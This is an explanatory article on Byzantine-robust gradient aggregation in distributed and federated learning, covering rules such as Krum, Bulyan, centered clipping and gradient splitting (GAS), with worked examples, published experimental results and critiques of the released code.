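# Block-wise robust aggregation of gradients in distributed learning with adversarial clients

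## What does a robust aggregation rule do, and why do long gradients weaken it?

Block-wise robust aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model across many computers when some may send false results. In distributed learning, a central server holds the model, while the training data stay with clients such as phones, hospitals or machines in a data centre. Each client computes a gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter, which describes how to change the parameters so that the model fits that client's data better. The server combines these gradients into one update. Distributed learning is usually called federated learning when the clients belong to different owners who want to keep their data private. The server then cannot inspect the data or monitor the local computation, so it cannot directly check whether a gradient is genuine.

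Since 2017, researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, formulas that replace the plain average and limit the damage a few false gradients can do. Several of the best-known rules get weaker as gradients get longer, and the gradient of even a small neural network has millions of entries. Block-wise methods cut each gradient into short blocks and apply a known rule to each block. They use the results either to build the update or to decide which clients to accept. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced gradient splitting (GAS), which uses them to decide which clients to accept.

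### One training round

Write n for the number of clients and d for the length of a gradient. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters w to every client. Client i trains on its own data for a while, ends up with slightly different parameters wᵢ, and sends back the difference gᵢ = w − wᵢ. The server averages what it receives and takes a step:

new w = w − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

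Then the next round begins. Strictly, gᵢ is the change in a client's local model, and it is a true gradient (times a step size) only if the client took a single step. Papers call both gradients, and the same aggregation rules apply to both. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each client sent d = 2,472,266 numbers per round.

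A single adversarial client can set the plain average to any value. Suppose that, in one coordinate, nine of ten clients send the value 1. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. It can do the same in all d coordinates at once. Unequal weights do not help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the server computes any fixed combination λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights, a single client can force the result to equal any vector U. If that is client n, it sends (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ. To produce exactly U, the client has to know what the others sent, which the proof allows. A client without that knowledge can still ruin the round by sending an enormous vector.

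A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector, alone or in collusion with others. The term comes from a 1982 paper on the "Byzantine generals problem", about computers that fail in arbitrary ways, and it covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine and the remaining n − f are honest. Ideally, the server would use the honest average, which is the mean of the honest clients' gradients, but it cannot identify the honest clients. A robust aggregation rule takes all n vectors and returns one that stays close to the honest average, whichever f clients are Byzantine and whatever they send. This is possible only when f is less than n/2.

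How close a rule can get depends a lot on the data. If every client draws its examples from the same distribution, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Honest gradients then differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks when each client uses more examples per step. With non-IID data, the distribution differs from client to client. For example, one phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly pictures of food. This makes honest gradients differ in a way that larger batches do not remove.

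### The base rules

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a server that, instead of averaging, picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose ten clients each send one number, and the eight honest ones send 1. One Byzantine client sends 1,001, and its partner sends about 112, which is then the mean of all ten values. The mean of a set of points minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks the partner's value, which is about 111 away from every honest one.

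Krum, the rule they proposed instead, leaves the most distant vectors out of the comparison. For each client i the server computes a score

s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 clients j closest to i

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, and it outputs the gradient with the lowest score. On the line above, each honest client has six neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while the partner scores about 74,000. The count n − f − 2 matters for the proof. It leaves out f + 1 clients, at least one of which must be honest, so any Byzantine client among the neighbours of an honest client is no farther away than some honest client is. The proof also needs n > 2f + 2.

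Krum uses one client's gradient and discards the rest. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) criticizes this as wasteful, because the server uses 1/n of the gradients when it could in principle use (n − f)/n of them. Multi-Krum instead averages m gradients. In the original version, the server picks the Krum winner, removes it from the list and repeats until it has picked m gradients, under the condition n − m > 2f + 2. Blanchard and colleagues also mentioned a variant that takes less computation, which computes the scores once and averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, but they left its proof open. Liu and colleagues count Multi-Krum among the rules that keep at least n − f gradients, which is more than the original condition permits. With n = 50 and f = 10, n − f is 40, but the condition limits m to 27.

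Two other rules treat each coordinate of the gradient separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values the clients sent for that coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest of those values and averages the remaining n − 2f. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of both rules.

The geometric median is the vector v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖. It is often called RFA, for robust federated averaging. Because the distances are not squared, a distant vector pulls v no harder than a nearby one. The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approximates it by repeated weighted averaging, giving less weight to vectors farther from the current guess.

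Bulyan, introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), combines both approaches. The server first runs Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f gradients. Then, in each coordinate, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be Byzantine.

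Centered clipping keeps everyone and limits how far each can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a guess v, normally the previous round's result, and compute

v + (1/n) · sum of (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

The rule shortens a gradient's difference from v to length τ if it is longer, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each of the n clients can therefore contribute at most τ/n to the move away from v. The rule was a response to the finding that median-like rules can fail even with IID data and no attacker. For one skewed noise distribution, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding clients does not close the gap.

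Finally, DnC (divide-and-conquer) comes from a 2021 paper by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, *Manipulating the Byzantine*. It samples coordinates at random to make the problem smaller, then uses a spectral test to remove clients whose gradients are outliers along the direction in which the gradients vary most. The server averages the remaining clients' gradients.

### How many gradients go into the output

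The rules differ widely in how much of what they receive they use. With 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the counts are these:

| Rule | What enters the output | n = 50, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median (RFA) | all gradients, distant ones at low weight | 50, weighted |
| Centered clipping | all gradients, distant ones shortened | 50, some shortened |
| Multi-Krum, in its larger version | the n − f lowest-scored gradients | 40 |
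| DnC | gradients that pass the outlier test, about n − f | about 40 |
| Trimmed mean | n − 2f values in each coordinate | 30 |
| Bulyan | n − 4f values in each coordinate | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | the middle value or two in each coordinate | 2 |
| Krum | one gradient | 1 |

Using few gradients is a sensible precaution when honest clients have similar data, because the aggregate is noisier but still points in the right direction. When the data are non-IID, each honest gradient the server drops may carry information that no other client has.

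*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a toy case in which robust rules fail without any attacker. If 26 clients hold the value +1 and 25 hold −1, the true mean is 0.02, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return 1. The same failure appears in the paper's training experiment, which split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, among 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% test accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. All four had scored above 97% on IID data. The three robust rules had in effect learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the others. Centered clipping, which discards no client, lost no accuracy (98.78%).

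Rules that average about n − f gradients are therefore desirable. However, they have to evaluate each gradient as a whole, which is a problem because gradients are long.

### The dimension problem

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described the difficulty in 2018. Suppose each honest gradient equals the true gradient plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In each coordinate, an honest gradient is typically about σ away from the honest average. The squared deviations over all d coordinates add up to about dσ², so the gradient is about σ√d away from the honest average. Two honest gradients are about σ√(2d) apart because their noise is independent.

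Suppose a Byzantine client sends the honest average with one coordinate shifted by σ√d. Its squared distance to an honest client is 2dσ², with dσ² from that client's noise and dσ² from the shift. Two honest clients are the same distance apart. For d = 2,472,266, √d is about 1,572, so the Byzantine client can shift one parameter by 1,572 standard deviations and be no farther from the honest clients than they are from each other. The shift would be obvious in that coordinate alone, because honest values rarely deviate by more than five or six standard deviations. But Euclidean distance adds it to about 2.5 million other squared differences, so the client doesn't stand out.

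Colluding clients can make Krum select a false vector. Suppose again that n = 50 and f = 10, and that all ten Byzantine clients send the same vector, shifted by 1,572 standard deviations in one coordinate. Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, and selects the vector with the lowest score. An honest client has 38 neighbours at squared distance 2dσ², so it scores 76dσ². A Byzantine client has nine identical copies at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours at squared distance 2dσ², so it scores 58dσ² and Krum outputs the false vector. The ten could increase the shift to roughly 2,000 standard deviations before an honest client had the lower score. A Multi-Krum that averages the 40 lowest-scoring vectors would include all ten false ones, which would move the average in that coordinate by a quarter of the shift, or 393 standard deviations for a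 shift of 1,572.

These figures assume that the noise is equally large in every coordinate, which is not true in real networks. In general, an attacker can shift a gradient by the square root of the summed variances without making it stand out. That distance is more than √d standard deviations for a coordinate with little noise and less for a noisy one. An attacker who can choose will presumably pick a coordinate that has little noise and matters to the model. Non-IID data allow a larger shift, because real differences between honest clients increase the distances between their gradients.

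El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault argue that one bad coordinate can matter even if training converges. Krum guarantees that training reaches a region where the true gradient is small. But a neural network's loss has many such regions, some of which produce useless models, and an attacker with leeway of order √d can steer training towards one of those. They built such an attack and showed that it works on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

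Krum's guarantee also depends on the dimension d. Blanchard and colleagues require the true gradient to be longer than η·σ√d, where η depends only on n and f. For 50 clients with 10 Byzantine, their formula gives η of about 19.6, so the root mean square of the true gradient's coordinates would have to be about 20 times the noise in them. Larger batches reduce this noise slowly, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

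Later analysis has tightened the bounds without removing the problem. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures a rule by a coefficient κ, defined so that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest gradients from that average. Up to constant factors, with n = 50 and f = 10, κ is 0.44 for the trimmed mean, 1.33 for Krum and 1.78 for both kinds of median, and no rule can get below 0.33. These values don't depend on d, but the average squared distance that κ multiplies does, since it equals dσ² under the noise model above. A κ of 1 therefore still permits an error of length σ√d, and for Krum all of that error can fall on one coordinate.

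Coordinate-wise rules force an attacker to spread its influence thinly over many coordinates, because the median of each coordinate lies between two values that honest clients sent as long as f is less than n/2. Bulyan has a second stage for this reason, and according to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* it cuts the attacker's leeway by a factor of √d. The drawback, shown in the table, is that ten of the fifty values are discarded, even though the clients that sent them may have had good reason to disagree.

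Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. Multi-Krum, RFA and DnC accepted many more Byzantine gradients on non-IID data than on IID data. The coordinate-wise median, Bulyan and RBTM, a relative of the trimmed mean, excluded the Byzantine gradients in both cases but lost accuracy on non-IID data because they also discarded honest gradients.

### Cutting up coordinates or mixing clients

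If the server cuts the d coordinates into p blocks and compares clients on one block at a time, each comparison involves only d/p coordinates, and the largest shift that fits within the honest spread falls from σ√d to σ√(d/p). For the AlexNet gradient, that is about 50 standard deviations with 1,000 blocks and about 16 with 10,000, instead of 1,572 without cutting. A Byzantine client can still make a shift of this size in every block, so the total length of its deviation need not shrink, but it can no longer concentrate all of that deviation in one parameter. The existing rule that a method applies to each block is called its base rule. Cutting does not change the output of the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, which already treat each coordinate separately, but it can greatly change the output of Krum or the geometric median.

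Other methods mix the clients' gradients before the base rule runs. In bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues randomly divide the clients into groups of s and pass only the group averages to the base rule. The variance between honest inputs falls by a factor of s, but one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group's average, so the Byzantine share of the inputs can grow s-fold. With 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, groups of two leave up to 10 bad averages out of 25, and groups of three leave up to 10 out of 17, which is a majority. Allouah and colleagues avoid random grouping with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself. Both methods bring honest inputs closer together, which helps when client data are non-IID, but neither shortens the vectors. Nearest-neighbour mixing chooses neighbours by distance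 over all d coordinates, so a large shift in one coordinate is as hard to notice as before. Cutting gradients into blocks makes such a shift easier to notice, but honest clients with different data still disagree within a block just as they do over the whole gradient.

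## How does gradient splitting decide which clients to accept?

Gradient splitting (GAS) uses the base rule only to choose which clients to accept. In each block, the server measures how far each client's gradient is from the base rule's output. It adds up each client's distances across the blocks, rejects the f clients with the largest totals, and averages the complete gradients of the others. Liu and colleagues designed the method after an experiment in which existing rules failed on non-IID data in two ways.

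### The motivating experiment

The experiment trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. All 50 clients took part in every round, and 10 of them were Byzantine. In the IID version, each client held 1,000 randomly chosen images. In the non-IID version, each client's share of each class came from a Dirichlet distribution, so one client might hold many pictures of trucks and hardly any of cats. The distribution's concentration parameter was 0.5, and smaller values make the shares more uneven. The Byzantine clients used the LIE attack, in which they all sent the honest average shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate.

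For each of six rules, Liu and colleagues tracked test accuracy and the share of aggregated gradients that came from honest clients. Averaging all the gradients gives an honest share of 80%. On non-IID data, the rules that kept many gradients also accepted some from attackers, while those that kept few lost accuracy.

Whatever the data, the squared distance of the LIE vector from the honest average is 1.5² = 2.25 times the average squared distance of the honest clients. With IID data, all honest gradients are about equally far from the average, because their noise adds up over millions of coordinates, so a vector 1.5 times as far out is easy to spot. With non-IID data, some honest clients are much farther out than others, and a few may be farther out than the attackers. A rule that has to keep 40 of the 50 vectors can then keep a Byzantine client and reject an unusual honest one, which makes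 the first failure less surprising.

Liu and colleagues attribute the first failure to the dimension problem and the second to the differences between honest clients. The evidence for the second explanation is more direct, because the experiment changed the data and kept the gradient's dimension fixed. The first explanation rests mostly on the earlier theoretical argument that an attacker's leeway grows with √d.

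GAS addresses both failures by letting a strict rule do the judging and then averaging n − f complete gradients.

### The algorithm

Write A for the base rule. In each round the server does the following:

1. It randomly divides the d coordinates into p blocks of at most ⌈d/p⌉ coordinates each (d/p rounded up). The blocks are the same for all clients. Write gᵢ[q] for client i's sub-vector on block q.

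2. It applies the base rule to each block separately, which gives one reference per block:

   r[q] = A(g₁[q], …, gₙ[q])

3. It gives each client a score, the sum over blocks of the client's distance from the reference:

   sᵢ = ‖gᵢ[1] − r[1]‖ + … + ‖gᵢ[p] − r[p]‖

4. It accepts the n − f clients with the lowest scores and uses the plain average of their whole gradients as the update.

Almost any familiar aggregation rule can serve as the base rule. With Multi-Krum, for example, the server runs a separate selection in each block, so a client's sub-vector may enter the reference in one block and not in another. These selections don't directly affect whether the server accepts the client, which depends only on the client's total score.

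Step 3 does not rescale the distances, so blocks with generally larger gradients count for more. Random division makes this effect small because each block gets a mixture of coordinates from all layers of the network, so the blocks have a similar scale.

The server always rejects exactly f clients. If it accepts some number b of Byzantine clients, it must therefore have rejected b honest ones, and its error is

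update − honest average = (sum of accepted Byzantine gradients − sum of rejected honest gradients) / (n − f)

When the server accepts an attacker by mistake, it adds a false gradient and loses a genuine one, often the most unusual of the honest gradients. If a round has fewer than f attackers, the server rejects some honest clients even when it ranks everyone correctly.

### The published code

The code that Liu and colleagues published with the paper, *byzantine gas*, draws a new random partition at every aggregation, so a client can't know the blocks when it prepares its gradient. The default is p = 1,000, which would cut the AlexNet gradient into 999 blocks of 2,473 coordinates and one of 1,739. When only some clients take part in a round, the simulation gives the server the exact number of Byzantine clients among them, which a real server would not know.

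The code compares the clients' local models instead of their gradients. All clients start the round from the same w, so in principle the distances between them are the same either way. But the vectors contain everything in the model's saved PyTorch state, so for a network with batch normalisation, the running statistics count towards the score along with the trained parameters.

Two lines in *byzantine gas* look like errors and are worth correcting before reusing the code. The Bulyan function, the default base rule, finds the values closest to the median in each coordinate but then averages their distances from the median instead of the values themselves. The attack function shifts the average by 1.5 times the variance, whereas LIE uses the standard deviation. Model parameters usually differ between clients by much less than 1, so their variance is much smaller than their standard deviation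 and the attack is far weaker. The paper's Bulyan results probably come from a different version, since a server that used this function without GAS would overwrite the model with numbers close to zero.

### A worked example

Take five clients, one of them Byzantine, and gradients with four coordinates. The base rule is the coordinate-wise median. In every coordinate at least two of the five values are zero and the median is zero, so the reference is (0, 0, 0, 0) however the server cuts the gradients. Each client's score is then just the sum of the lengths of its own sub-vectors:

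| Client | Gradient | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 2 | Score, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Byzantine | (−1.9, −1.9, −1.9, −1.9) | 3.8 | 5.37 | 7.6 |

With a single block, the attacker's score is √(4 × 1.9²) = 3.8. The fourth honest client scores 4, so the server rejects it and accepts the attacker. The resulting update is (−0.225, −0.225, −0.475, −0.475), which is 1.69 away from the honest average of (1.25, 0.25, 0, 0).

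With two blocks of two coordinates, the attacker's deviation has length √(2 × 1.9²) = 2.69 in each block, and its score rises to 5.37. The fourth honest client deviates in only one coordinate, so its score stays at 4. The server now rejects the attacker and recovers the honest average exactly, and in this example it does so for every random division of the coordinates.

### Why the references are not the update

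The server already has a robust estimate for every block. Liu and colleagues consider it inappropriate to concatenate these estimates and use the result as the update when the data are non-IID, because honest clients' gradients differ within a block too and the estimate can be far from their average.

In the example, the concatenated reference is the zero vector, which is 1.27 away from the honest average. The median discards the fourth honest client's value of 4, although this client contributes most of the honest average. The plain average of all five clients has a smaller error, 0.93, because this attack is mild. GAS with two blocks uses the same zero vector as its reference but has no error.

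A poor estimate can work as a reference because the server only uses it to rank the clients. Suppose the reference is off by a vector e. By the triangle inequality, each client's distance in block q changes by at most ‖e[q]‖, so its score changes by at most the sum of these norms over all blocks. If every Byzantine client would score higher than every honest one by more than twice that sum with an exact reference, the server still rejects exactly the Byzantine clients. If the server instead used the reference as the update, the whole error would enter the model.

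Liu and colleagues report a case of this kind from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The geometric median on its own failed to train a usable model there, but GAS did well with it as the base rule. They also found that, under the LIE attack on CIFAR-10, the update was much closer to the honest average with GAS than without it for all six base rules.

For the coordinate-wise median, the plain rule and concatenation are identical, so this second result is a fair test of GAS against using the references directly. With Multi-Krum or the geometric median, the two differ, so the result doesn't show how well concatenation would have done.

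GAS still depends on the reference being closer to honest clients than to attackers. This condition can fail when most honest gradients form a dense group away from the honest average. The reference then tends to fall inside the group, so honest clients outside it get high scores. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack, STRIKE, that hides Byzantine gradients inside such a group.

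### What the score measures

A client's score is a mixed norm of its deviation from the reference, computed by taking the Euclidean length of the deviation in each block and adding these lengths. With p = 1 block, the score is the Euclidean distance to the reference. With p = d blocks, each block has one coordinate, so the score is the sum of the absolute differences.

Between these extremes, the score depends on how v is distributed over the blocks as well as on its length:

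‖v‖ ≤ score ≤ √p · ‖v‖

The score equals the lower limit when the deviation falls entirely in one block, and the upper limit when every block has an equal share. GAS therefore penalises an evenly spread deviation more than a concentrated one of the same Euclidean length, by a factor of up to √p, which is about 32 for 1,000 blocks. In the example, the attacker's deviation was perfectly even, so its score grew from 3.8 to 3.8 × √2 = 5.37 with two blocks and to 3.8 × 2 = 7.6 with four, while the fourth honest client's score did not change.

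More blocks can also make the server's choice worse. If the fourth honest client instead sends (2, 2, 2, 2) and the attacker sends (−4.1, 0, 0, 0), the median is still zero in every coordinate. With one block, the attacker scores 4.1 and the honest client 4, so the server rejects the attacker. With two blocks, the honest client's score rises to 5.66 while the attacker's stays at 4.1, so the server rejects the honest client. Splitting the gradient therefore helps when the attacker's deviation is more even than that of the honest clients it competes with, and hurts when it is less even.

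Random division also limits how much ranking clients by score can differ from ranking them by ordinary distance. If a client's deviation v is spread over many more coordinates than there are blocks (p), every block gets about the same share of it, and the score is close to √p · ‖v‖. The factor √p is the same for every client, so it does not change the ranking. With 1,000 blocks, the ranking therefore changes mainly for clients whose deviation is concentrated in a few thousand or fewer of the roughly 2.5 million coordinates.

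The LIE attack shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose the reference equals the honest average, honest deviations are Gaussian, and a LIE client is exactly 1.5 standard deviations from the average in every coordinate. With p = 1, the LIE client's score is 1.5 times that of a typical honest client. With p = d, the ratio is 1.88, because a Gaussian variable is on average only 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. With 1,000 blocks of about 2,500 coordinates, the ratio is still very close to 1.5 unless a few coordinates dominate each block. Real gradients are less regular, and the effect on them may be larger.

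The number of blocks also changes the reference, unless the base rule works coordinate by coordinate. Plain Krum with one block uses a single client's gradient as the whole reference, but with 1,000 blocks it can take each block from a different client. A Byzantine vector that looks ordinary over the whole gradient may also stand out within one block, in which case the base rule leaves it out of the reference for that block.

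This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit of GAS comes from splitting and how much from averaging the gradients of the n − f clients closest to a robust reference, which a server could do without splitting. Liu and colleagues varied p from 100 to d with Multi-Krum and Bulyan as base rules, and found the best accuracy at intermediate values. They did not include p = 1 in this comparison, which would separate the two effects better, especially with the median as base rule.

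### Computing cost

GAS requires nothing extra from the clients, which send the same gradients as before. The server's main computation is running the base rule p times on vectors of length d/p. Measuring the distances to the references takes about nd further steps, and averaging the accepted gradients takes (n − f)d.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) reports that Krum needs on the order of n²d steps and the coordinate-wise median on the order of nd. Both counts are proportional to d, so running either rule on p blocks of length d/p takes about as many steps as running it once on the whole gradient. For 50 clients and the AlexNet gradient, n²d is about 6.2 billion and nd is about 0.12 billion, and computing the distances in GAS adds only about 2% to Krum's computation. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 method by Data and Diggavi for non-IID data, which needs at least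 on the order of d² steps, or about six trillion here.

In practice, p small computations can take much longer than one large one. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, timed several rules on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, using gradients of about 700,000 coordinates and p = 1,000 for GAS. The times are averages over 1,000 aggregations, in milliseconds:

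| Rule | 25 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 49 | 228 | 956 |
| GAS with Krum | 146 | 226 | 232 |
| Bulyan | 50 | 225 | 1,073 |
| GAS with Bulyan | 239 | 323 | 333 |

Özfatura and colleagues conclude that GAS slows Multi-Krum and Bulyan considerably, and they attribute this to the implementation. Their figures show a slowdown only for smaller groups of clients. With 25 clients, the rules take three to five times as long with GAS as without it, but with 100 clients, adding GAS cuts the time to less than a third.

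The operation counts don't explain why GAS is faster, so the plain rules were probably programmed less efficiently. From 25 to 100 clients, the time for plain Multi-Krum grows about twentyfold, slightly more than the sixteenfold growth expected from n² scaling. The time for GAS with Krum grows by only 60%, from about 0.15 to 0.23 milliseconds per block, which looks like mostly fixed overhead for starting each of the 1,000 small computations. If so, processing many blocks at once would remove much of this overhead, while raising p to 100,000 with this code would make each aggregation take 15 seconds or more.

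Splitting the gradient may also help when the model is too large for one server. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* points out that if several machines each hold part of the parameters, the coordinate-wise median requires no communication between them, while Krum and the geometric median do. With GAS, each machine could split its own part, compute the references, and share only one partial score per client. The machines would add up these scores to decide which clients to accept. The split would be random only within each machine's part, not across the whole gradient, and Liu and colleagues did not test this variant.

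## What other ways are there to cut up gradients and combine the results?

GAS cuts gradients at random and uses the blocks only to score clients. A server could instead cut between the network's layers, and a group of computers without a server can give each member one part to aggregate. A server can also join the block results into an update, accept or reject each client separately in each block, count how many blocks look suspicious, or change the weight of each block.

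### Where to cut

Most alternatives cut gradients between layers. Parameters in the same layer have related functions and tend to have similar scales, so it makes sense to compare clients within a layer. But layers vary widely in size. In *LEGATO*, Varma, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied a small image classifier with eight groups of parameters, ranging from 10 biases in the last layer to 1,179,648 weights in the first dense layer, which make up 98% of the network's 1,199,882 parameters.

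Cutting by layer therefore does little to reduce the dimension problem in the large dense layer, where it is worst. The largest shift an attacker can hide is about √d standard deviations, which is 1,095 for this whole network and still 1,086 within that layer. Eight random blocks of equal size would reduce it to 387 in every block. The limit is much lower in the small layers. An attacker could shift one of the 32 biases in the first convolutional layer by less than six standard deviations. Layer boundaries are also fixed and known to every client, so an attacker can choose the largest layer in advance.

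### Joining the base rule's outputs

García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, proposed Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, which concatenates the results for each layer. It has four steps:

1. The server computes the median length of the clients' gradients and shortens longer ones to that length.
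2. It cuts the gradients between layers.
3. It runs a base rule such as Krum on each layer, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) instead of Euclidean distance.
4. It joins the outputs into one update.

With Krum as the base rule for each layer, the first layer of the update may come from one client and the second from another. The gradient is cut by layer because plain Krum's choice of client depends mostly on the largest layer. In the smaller of the two networks that García-Márquez and colleagues trained, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer has about 600, so a client's convolutional layer hardly affects whether Krum picks that client.

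They justify replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance by pointing out that both rank neighbours in the same order when the vectors have equal length. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length r is 2r² times their cosine distance. But step 1 shortens only the longer half of the gradients, so the lengths are still unequal and the two distances can rank neighbours differently. Clipping is necessary because cosine distance ignores length, and a client could otherwise send an enormous vector in a plausible direction. Clipping matters most for EfficientNet-B0, the larger network, where very large changes to the batch-normalisation layers can make the model useless.

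The experiments used six image-classification tasks. One of them, CelebA-S, is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, and in its non-IID version each of 1,800 clients holds the photographs of one person. Two of the three base rules differ from their usual definitions. "GeoMed" picks the client's gradient that is closest to all the others in total, and "Bulyan" averages the five gradients with the lowest Krum scores, which makes it a small Multi-Krum. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds, first without an attack and then with one:

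| Base rule and data | Unchanged | Layers only | Cosine and clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 84.4 / 83.6 | 86.5 / 86.0 | 83.6 / 83.8 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| GeoMed, CIFAR-10 | 83.7 / 83.8 | 87.7 / 86.5 | 83.8 / 83.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| "Bulyan", CIFAR-10 | 82.8 / 82.6 | 82.8 / 82.7 | 94.6 / 94.6 | 94.6 / 94.3 |
| Krum, non-IID CelebA-S | 72.4 / 72.3 | 71.2 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.7 | 88.5 / 88.7 |
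| GeoMed, non-IID CelebA-S | 87.1 / 87.6 | 85.3 / 80.5 | 85.6 / 85.8 | 89.4 / 89.7 |
| "Bulyan", non-IID CelebA-S | 81.0 / 82.9 | 78.9 / 75.7 | 90.1 / 90.4 | 90.2 / 89.9 |

The full method had higher average accuracy than the unchanged rule in every case, including the tasks not shown here. Cutting by layer alone gave much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of Krum and GeoMed by two to four points but did not improve Bulyan. On non-IID CelebA-S, it lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by as much as seven points. The exception was Krum under attack, which rose from 72.3% to 84.1%. Layerwise Krum was 13 points more accurate with the attack than without it. I would not expect an attack to help, so these runs probably vary a lot.

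García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that "Bulyan" gains nothing from layers because averaging five gradients already balances the layers. Its twelve-point gain from cosine distance and clipping is harder to explain. It may arise because gradients with many entries are often nearly perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between two of them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. Krum scores then favour the clients whose models changed least, and cosine distance removes that preference. The experiment always applied cosine distance and clipping together, so it can't separate their effects.

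The attack was also fairly easy to defend against. Adversarial clients trained on partly random labels and then multiplied the change in their model by the number of clients, which would let a single client overwrite the model if the server used a plain average. But a distance-based rule can easily avoid such a large vector, and unchanged Krum lost less than one point to the attack on either dataset in the table. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the rules train on honest gradients than of how they would perform under a subtle attack such as LIE.

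### One part for each peer

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) cut gradients to divide the work of aggregation among computers in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. Their method is meant for volunteers or small research groups who pool their computers to train a large model but have no central server they all trust. Each of the n computers, called peers, cuts its gradient into n parts and sends part j to peer j. Each peer then aggregates the parts it receives and sends the result back to the others. If a gradient has d entries, each peer transfers on the order of d numbers, whereas a central server would have to receive nd.

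The base rule is centered clipping, which the peers apply to each part separately and repeat until the result stops changing. Gorbunov and colleagues call this ButterflyClip. Because the limit on a peer's influence applies to each part, a Byzantine peer can't save up its influence for one of them. However, it can now cheat in a new way, by returning a false result for the part it aggregates. The full protocol, BTARD, makes both kinds of cheating detectable:

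1. A public random seed fixes which training examples each peer uses, so any other peer can recompute its gradient.
2. Before sending its parts, each peer publishes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and the peer can't change the data afterwards without the mismatch showing.
3. Each peer aggregates its part and publishes a hash of the result. Only then do the peers jointly draw a random direction z.
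4. For every part, each peer publishes one number: the inner product of z with the clipped difference between its own vector and the result. When centered clipping has converged, the clipped differences add up to zero, so these numbers must too. If the aggregating peer returned a different vector, they almost certainly will not.
5. In each round, a few randomly chosen validators recompute another peer's gradient instead of computing their own. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

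The checks require each peer to exchange about n² extra numbers, regardless of model size. This is small compared with d when the model is large and the group is moderate in size.

In the main experiment, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Seven were Byzantine peers that behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The attacks included reversed gradients, flipped labels, old gradients and LIE. The protocol usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except LIE. Recovering from LIE required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and ordinary centered clipping, all run on a trusted server, failed against most attacks. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

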